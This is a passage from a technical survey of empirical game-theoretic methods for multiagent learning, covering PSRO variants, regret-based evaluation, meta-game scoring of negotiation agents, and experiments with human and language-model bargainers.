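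A tree also permits a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame starts at a position that the player to move can identify with certainty. It contains everything that can follow, and it never separates positions that a player can't tell apart. Requiring equilibrium in every subgame rules out empty threats. Suppose a negotiator's strategy is to walk away from any offer worth less than 8 points, even though walking away is worth only 2. If the other side gives in, the negotiator never has to carry out the threat, so the two strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. But in the subgame after an offer of 7, walking away earns the negotiator 2 points instead of 7, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect. To find a subgame perfect equilibrium, Konicki and colleagues solve the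 smallest subgames first, keep those solutions fixed and work back to the start.

Their main test was a bargaining game with five to seven items and five rounds of alternating offers. Each player had a private outside offer to fall back on and could reveal whether it was high or low. The tree version had lower regret than ordinary PSRO even at $M = 1$. With $M$ at 4 or 8, training against subgame perfect equilibria reduced regret faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria, and the differences were statistically significant ($p$ = 0.007 and 0.006) when they measured progress by the regret of the model's Nash equilibrium. They made this comparison for five values of $M$ and two measures of progress, and the results for the other values were weaker and less consistent. Intermediate values probably worked best because a larger tree covers more of the game but spreads a fixed number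 of simulations more thinly.

Subgame perfect targets also did better in the two best-performing versions of a second game, an abstract relative of Goofspiel. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria with empty threats are easy to exploit in the full game, but they haven't tested this. When players have private information, few positions start a subgame, so subgame perfection rules out little. In 2026 the researchers turned to perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which each choice must be the best one given the player's beliefs about the hidden information, and those beliefs must fit the other players' strategies.

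### Tests by other researchers

All of these comparisons use PSRO or a closely related method as the baseline. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) asked whether simpler policy-gradient methods do just as well. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to higher reward. Both sides trained at the same time, which can lead to cycling, but the three methods tested limit the size of each update and encourage some randomness.

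Rudolph and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods with PSRO and three other game-theoretic methods in five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are much larger than Leduc poker, but the researchers could still compute regret exactly. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then reran the best five with new random seeds, a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the game-theoretic methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium in only some runs.

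The result covers only the original PSRO of 2017, not RRD or the methods of Smith and colleagues. Four of the five games are alike, and early experiments suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The study still weakens the case for plain PSRO when the goal is a single strong strategy for a zero-sum game. It is less relevant to EGTA, which also aims to model how strategies interact and often deals with games that aren't zero-sum. PSRO can also use a policy-gradient method to train its best responses, as Zhang and colleagues did.

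Other researchers have continued to improve the solver. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from the even mixture, AlphaEvolve produced a solver called SHOR-PSRO, which the researchers selected using four games and tested on 14 more. With exact best responses and 100 rounds, SHOR-PSRO ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest regret on 12.

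In the February 2026 abstract, Li and colleagues attributed SHOR-PSRO's success to a blend of two rules whose balance shifts during the run. In a later version of the paper, they found that removing either the blend or the shift slightly improved results on the test games. They then wrote a simpler solver by hand, which keeps a running total of how far each strategy's payoff is above or below the average and gives weight only to strategies with a positive total. Its regret on a typical test game was about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. These findings all come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

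Zhang and colleagues proved that for any solver that uses only the payoff table, including RRD, there are games of any size in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add every strategy, even with exact best responses. Their alternative, Global PSRO, trains several candidate strategies against different mixtures. It estimates how low the full-game regret could go if each candidate were added to the model, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. Wang and Wellman's explanation instead concerns the regret of the target before a strategy is added. In 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO's final figure was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for equilibrium targets and 0.366 for projected replicator dynamics, with the same total number of training steps. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium targets did slightly better.

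Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used RRD as a baseline, so RRD's advantage over projected replicator dynamics in Leduc poker doesn't show how it would compare with these newer solvers. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues cite RRD as an example of deliberately stopping a solver early, but the main comparison they describe is with an online form of double oracle that resets its strategy weights whenever it adds a new strategy.

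## How can learned strategies be judged when results depend on the opponent?

Most of the comparisons between solvers use regret, which is defined for a strategy profile rather than a set of strategies. To score an empirical game, a researcher must first choose a profile from it, and the way of choosing can change which method looks best. Judging a whole training algorithm or a finished negotiator is harder still, because its payoff depends on the opponent.

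### Scoring a set of strategies

Researchers often score each method by its own profile, using the even mixture it trains against for fictitious play and the equilibrium of its model for double oracle. Wang and colleagues found this practice in several published studies, including one from Wellman's group, and in the code of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. They used the three-strategy game from the first section to show the problem with this practice.

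In the second round, both methods have a model containing a1 and a3, so neither has explored better than the other. Fictitious play still seems to be ahead, because its even mixture of a1 and a3 has a summed full-game regret of 3, while double oracle's equilibrium, a3 against a3, has a regret of 4. In the third round, double oracle adds a2 and its regret falls to zero. Fictitious play produces a3 again, because a3 earns 1.5 against the even mixture and a2 earns 1.05. Its mixture now counts a3 twice, which lowers its regret to about 2.73 although its model hasn't changed. A round later, fictitious play adds a2, so its model contains the full game's equilibrium, but its mixture gives a2 a probability of only one quarter and still has a regret of 2.05.

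Wang and colleagues therefore apply the same solver to every method's models, whichever solver guided the training. If both methods' models are solved for equilibrium, the methods tie at 4 in the second round, and double oracle does better in the third, with 0 against 4. Scoring each method by its own mixture still makes sense for someone who intends to play that mixture. In EGTA, though, an analyst can solve the finished model in any way, so the methods should be compared by the strategies their models contain.

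The ideal common measure would use the best profile that the model contains. This is the minimum-regret constrained profile:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \sum_i \mathrm{regret}_i(\sigma)$$

$\Delta(X)$ is the set of profiles that use only the model's strategies, but regret still includes gains from switching to any strategy in the full game. Suppose the model contains a1 and a3, and both players use a3 with probability $p$. Against this mixture, a2 earns $0.1 + 1.9p$ and a3 earns $3(1-p)$. The mixture earns 0 against itself, so each player's regret is the larger of these two payoffs. Raising $p$ increases the first and reduces the second, so regret is lowest where they are equal, at $p$ = 2.9/4.9, or about 59%. The players' summed regret is then about 2.45, compared with 3 for the even mixture and 4 for the equilibrium.

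Adding a strategy to the model can't raise this minimum, which is zero exactly when the model contains an equilibrium of the full game. But it can raise the regret of the model's own equilibrium, as it did in the four-strategy example from the first section.

Finding the profile takes a lot of computation. Calculating the regret of one candidate mixture requires finding a best response in the full game, which may mean a whole run of deep reinforcement learning, and the search has to try many mixtures. The search can also get stuck at a mixture that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

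Wang and colleagues tried an estimate of regret that takes less computation. It is calculated as if each player knew which pure strategy the opponent had drawn before choosing a response. That player would earn at least as much as one who knows only the mixture, so the estimate is an upper bound on regret. In a two-player game it needs one best response for each opponent strategy in the model, however many mixtures the search tries. They tested it on 30 small models drawn from a random zero-sum game with 200 strategies. The profile chosen using the estimate had lower full-game regret than the model's equilibrium in 22 cases, the same in two and higher in six.

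For poker, Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule. They scored every method with the solver, among those under study, whose profiles had the lowest full-game regret. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics had a large lead over double oracle when each was scored by its own solver, but the gap almost vanished when both were scored by equilibrium. However, the equilibria had fairly high regret, and the mixtures from projected replicator dynamics had less, even in the models that double oracle had built. When those mixtures were used to score both methods, the two improved at a similar rate early on, and projected replicator dynamics later held a small, steady lead.

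Scoring every method with the same solver isn't enough if that solver is a poor one. Double oracle's regret in Leduc poker, when scored by the even mixture, rose for much of the run, even though its model was only gaining strategies. Wang and colleagues suspect that its later strategies exploit particular weaknesses in the current equilibrium but otherwise play poker badly. Such strategies belong in the model because they expose bad solutions, but an even mixture gives them as much weight as good strategies.

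All of these measures require regret in the full game. Researchers can't compute this for a game as large as the attack-graph game, so they have to use the combined game, despite the faults described earlier.

### Scoring a training algorithm

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum expected payoff, so distance from equilibrium is a reasonable way to score an algorithm. Negotiation has many equilibria that are not interchangeable. Two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed can learn different conventions for making offers. The negotiator from each run may then do well against a copy of itself but badly against the negotiator from the other run.

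Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game, the meta-game. A player who picks an algorithm sends in a negotiator that the algorithm has trained. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train every algorithm on the game several times with different seeds. Li and Wellman used ten.
2. Play every trained negotiator against every other, in both seats, and record the average payoffs. They ran 20,000 plays per pairing.
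3. For each algorithm, draw ten of its ten runs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. The algorithm's strategy in the meta-game is an even mixture of the runs drawn.
4. Build the payoff table between algorithms, find an equilibrium and calculate the scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times, and use the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty.

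Redrawing from the same data in this way is called bootstrapping. It takes no further training or play, since step 2 already supplies every payoff.

The main score measures how much a player would lose by choosing an algorithm while the opponent plays the meta-game's equilibrium. It applies Wright's measure for single strategies to whole algorithms. An algorithm that the equilibrium uses scores zero. The alternative, average payoff against all opponents, gives a win over a weak opponent as much weight as a win over a strong one.

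The test game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of item. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, but they value the items differently and neither knows the other's values. Without a deal, both get nothing. One version allowed ten rounds with no penalty for delay, which makes the end of the game close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The other allowed 30 rounds, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending in a breakdown and cut the value of a deal by 6.5%.

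Li and Wellman entered 14 learning methods and three hand-written strategies. The learners had networks of about the same size and roughly equal amounts of training. This table gives the regret, in points out of ten, of some of them:

| Method | Ten rounds, no cost of delay | 30 rounds, costly delay |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Search in both training and play | 0.010 | 0.005 |
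| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 0.488 |
| Self-play with PPO | 0.766 | 0.749 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 0.360 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.542 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 1.918 |

R-NaD, the self-play method behind DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego, trains on a series of games altered to keep learning stable. PPO is a common policy-gradient method. Fictitious co-play trains against self-play agents of different skill levels. Tough never accepts an offer and always asks for as much as it can get, while Soft always accepts.

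The same four methods came first in both versions, and three of them used search. Before each move, a searching agent works out what the other side's values could be, given the offers so far, and simulates 200 continuations. Li and Wellman added search to five kinds of trained network, and it lowered the regret of all five in both versions, though the searching agents used more computation per move. The differences between the top methods are too small to rank them. In the ten-round game, the 95% margins were 0.020 for the first method and 0.046 for the second.

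PSRO did better than self-play with PPO, although it also used PPO to train its best responses. This qualifies Rudolph and colleagues' finding that PSRO never outperformed policy-gradient methods in zero-sum games. But R-NaD, which also relies on self-play, beat PSRO by a wide margin.

Average payoff and regret rank the algorithms differently. In the ten-round game, self-play with PPO plus search came third by average payoff and eighth by regret. Li and Wellman also recorded which algorithm was the best response to each algorithm. Self-play methods were often the best response to themselves, a sign that they had adapted to their own conventions. Fictitious co-play and one other method that trains against an even mixture of opponents showed little of this.

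Regret against an equilibrium also has a weakness, because the score depends on which equilibrium the researcher uses. Suppose algorithms A and B each earn 5 against their own kind and 0 against each other. If everyone uses A, then A has zero regret and B has a regret of 5. If everyone uses B, the scores are reversed. Both situations are equilibria. An even mixture of A and B is also an equilibrium, and both algorithms have zero regret against it. Li and Wellman use the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly, which in this example is the even mixture. They choose it because it rewards doing well against a wider range of sensible opponents.

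The score also depends on which algorithms are compared. If a third algorithm earned 4 against both A and B, it would beat the 2.5 that they earn against the even mixture. That mixture would no longer be an equilibrium, and A and B would have to be scored again against a new one. In the negotiation study, the two leading search methods were very often part of the equilibrium, so the regrets largely show how well each method bargains with those two. The bootstrap margins describe how much results vary between seeds for a fixed list of algorithms with fixed settings, so they don't cover this dependence.

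### Negotiating with people

Human opponents come from outside the pool of trained agents, so they give a partial check on such rankings. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play a ten-turn version of Deal or No Deal and had people bargain with them for real money. Wellman co-authored this DeepMind study, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*.

The agents came from PSRO with search built into the best responses. During training, a network learns to predict the opponent's hidden values from the offers made so far, and each simulated continuation starts from one of these predictions. The agent also uses the opponent's offers to update the probability that it is facing each strategy in the training target, which is evidence that Mixed-Oracles does not use. If two strategies are equally likely at first, and the opponent makes an offer that one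 would make with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.2, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

Some of the training targets came from bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal:

$$\max_{\sigma} \prod_i \big(u_i(\sigma) - d_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is what player $i$ gets without an agreement. A split of 5 and 5 scores 25, while 9 and 1 scores only 9, so the product rewards both a large total and an even division. In a separate three-player trading game, solvers based on this idea made up five of the six that came closest to outcomes where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

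Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained 112 agents and held tournaments to choose two highly competitive ones, the most cooperative one and the fairest one, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' payoffs. They added a deep Q-network trained by self-play. The study recruited 346 people online, and each played five games. In 483 games between two people, all but one ended in a deal, and the average payoff was 6.93. In 547 games between a person and an agent, 96.2% ended in a deal, with these average payoffs:

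| Agent | Person's payoff | Agent's payoff | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play Q-network | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

The Q-network earned the most for itself, although its margin of error overlaps those of the cooperative and fair agents. The two competitive agents earned the least for themselves, and their games had the lowest joint payoffs. The fair agent's games came closest to the result that people reached with each other, and the researchers call the two comparable in the version of the paper published in 2025. The 95% intervals for the average payoff overlap, at 6.34 to 7.01 for the fair agent's games and 6.72 to 7.14 for games between people. The product of payoffs is 44.2 for the fair agent's games and would be 48.0 for two people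 earning 6.93 each. The fair agent, which was chosen for its fairness in games among agents, earned 1.41 points less than its human partners.

The ranking changed when the agents played people instead of one another. Among agents, the product of payoffs was 44.51 for the cooperative agent, 42.56 for the fair one and 23.48 for the Q-network, which was below both competitive agents. With people, the fair agent scored 44.23 and the cooperative one 41.35, while the Q-network rose to 38.12, well above both competitive agents. Li, Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the cooperative agent had adapted too closely to conventions that only other agents shared. The fair agent may have been more flexible, they write, because its training target gave real weight to many different opponents and because it learned from the product of both sides' payoffs rather than its own payoff alone.

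### Language models as bargainers

A language model can bargain from a prompt that describes the rules, without training in the game. In 2025 the Michigan group applied the meta-game framework to such agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues. Each agent was one strategy in the meta-game, which included nine variants of language models, hand-written strategies, and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

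Smithline and colleagues used equilibria of the meta-game as the opponent, as Li and Wellman had done. They scored each agent on its regret, the total payoff of both sides and envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would prefer the other's share. Margins of error again came from bootstrapping. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the best combination of total payoff and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. In Li and Wellman's study, too, methods with low regret generally had a high product of payoffs, which makes sense in a game where both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

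A rigid Tough strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Tough did badly among the strategies Li and Wellman compared, with higher regret than every learning method, so a strategy that is poor overall can still reveal weaknesses in others. Scoring against the equilibrium can miss these weaknesses, because opponents outside the equilibrium get no weight. Conceding to a rigid bargainer can be reasonable within a single game, since a small share is worth more than no deal, but rigidity becomes profitable if enough agents concede.

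Adding strategic advice to the prompt step by step reduced blatant mistakes, so a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

The ranking of companies is out of date, because newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o (2024) and o3-mini (early 2025). *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games that involve dividing items, bargaining over treaties or setting a shared budget. More capable models increased the joint payoff but also took more of it from weaker opponents, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of the leading models of the time. Gaps in capability had the least effect in treaty bargaining. How unequally the joint payoff is divided therefore depends on which models face each other.
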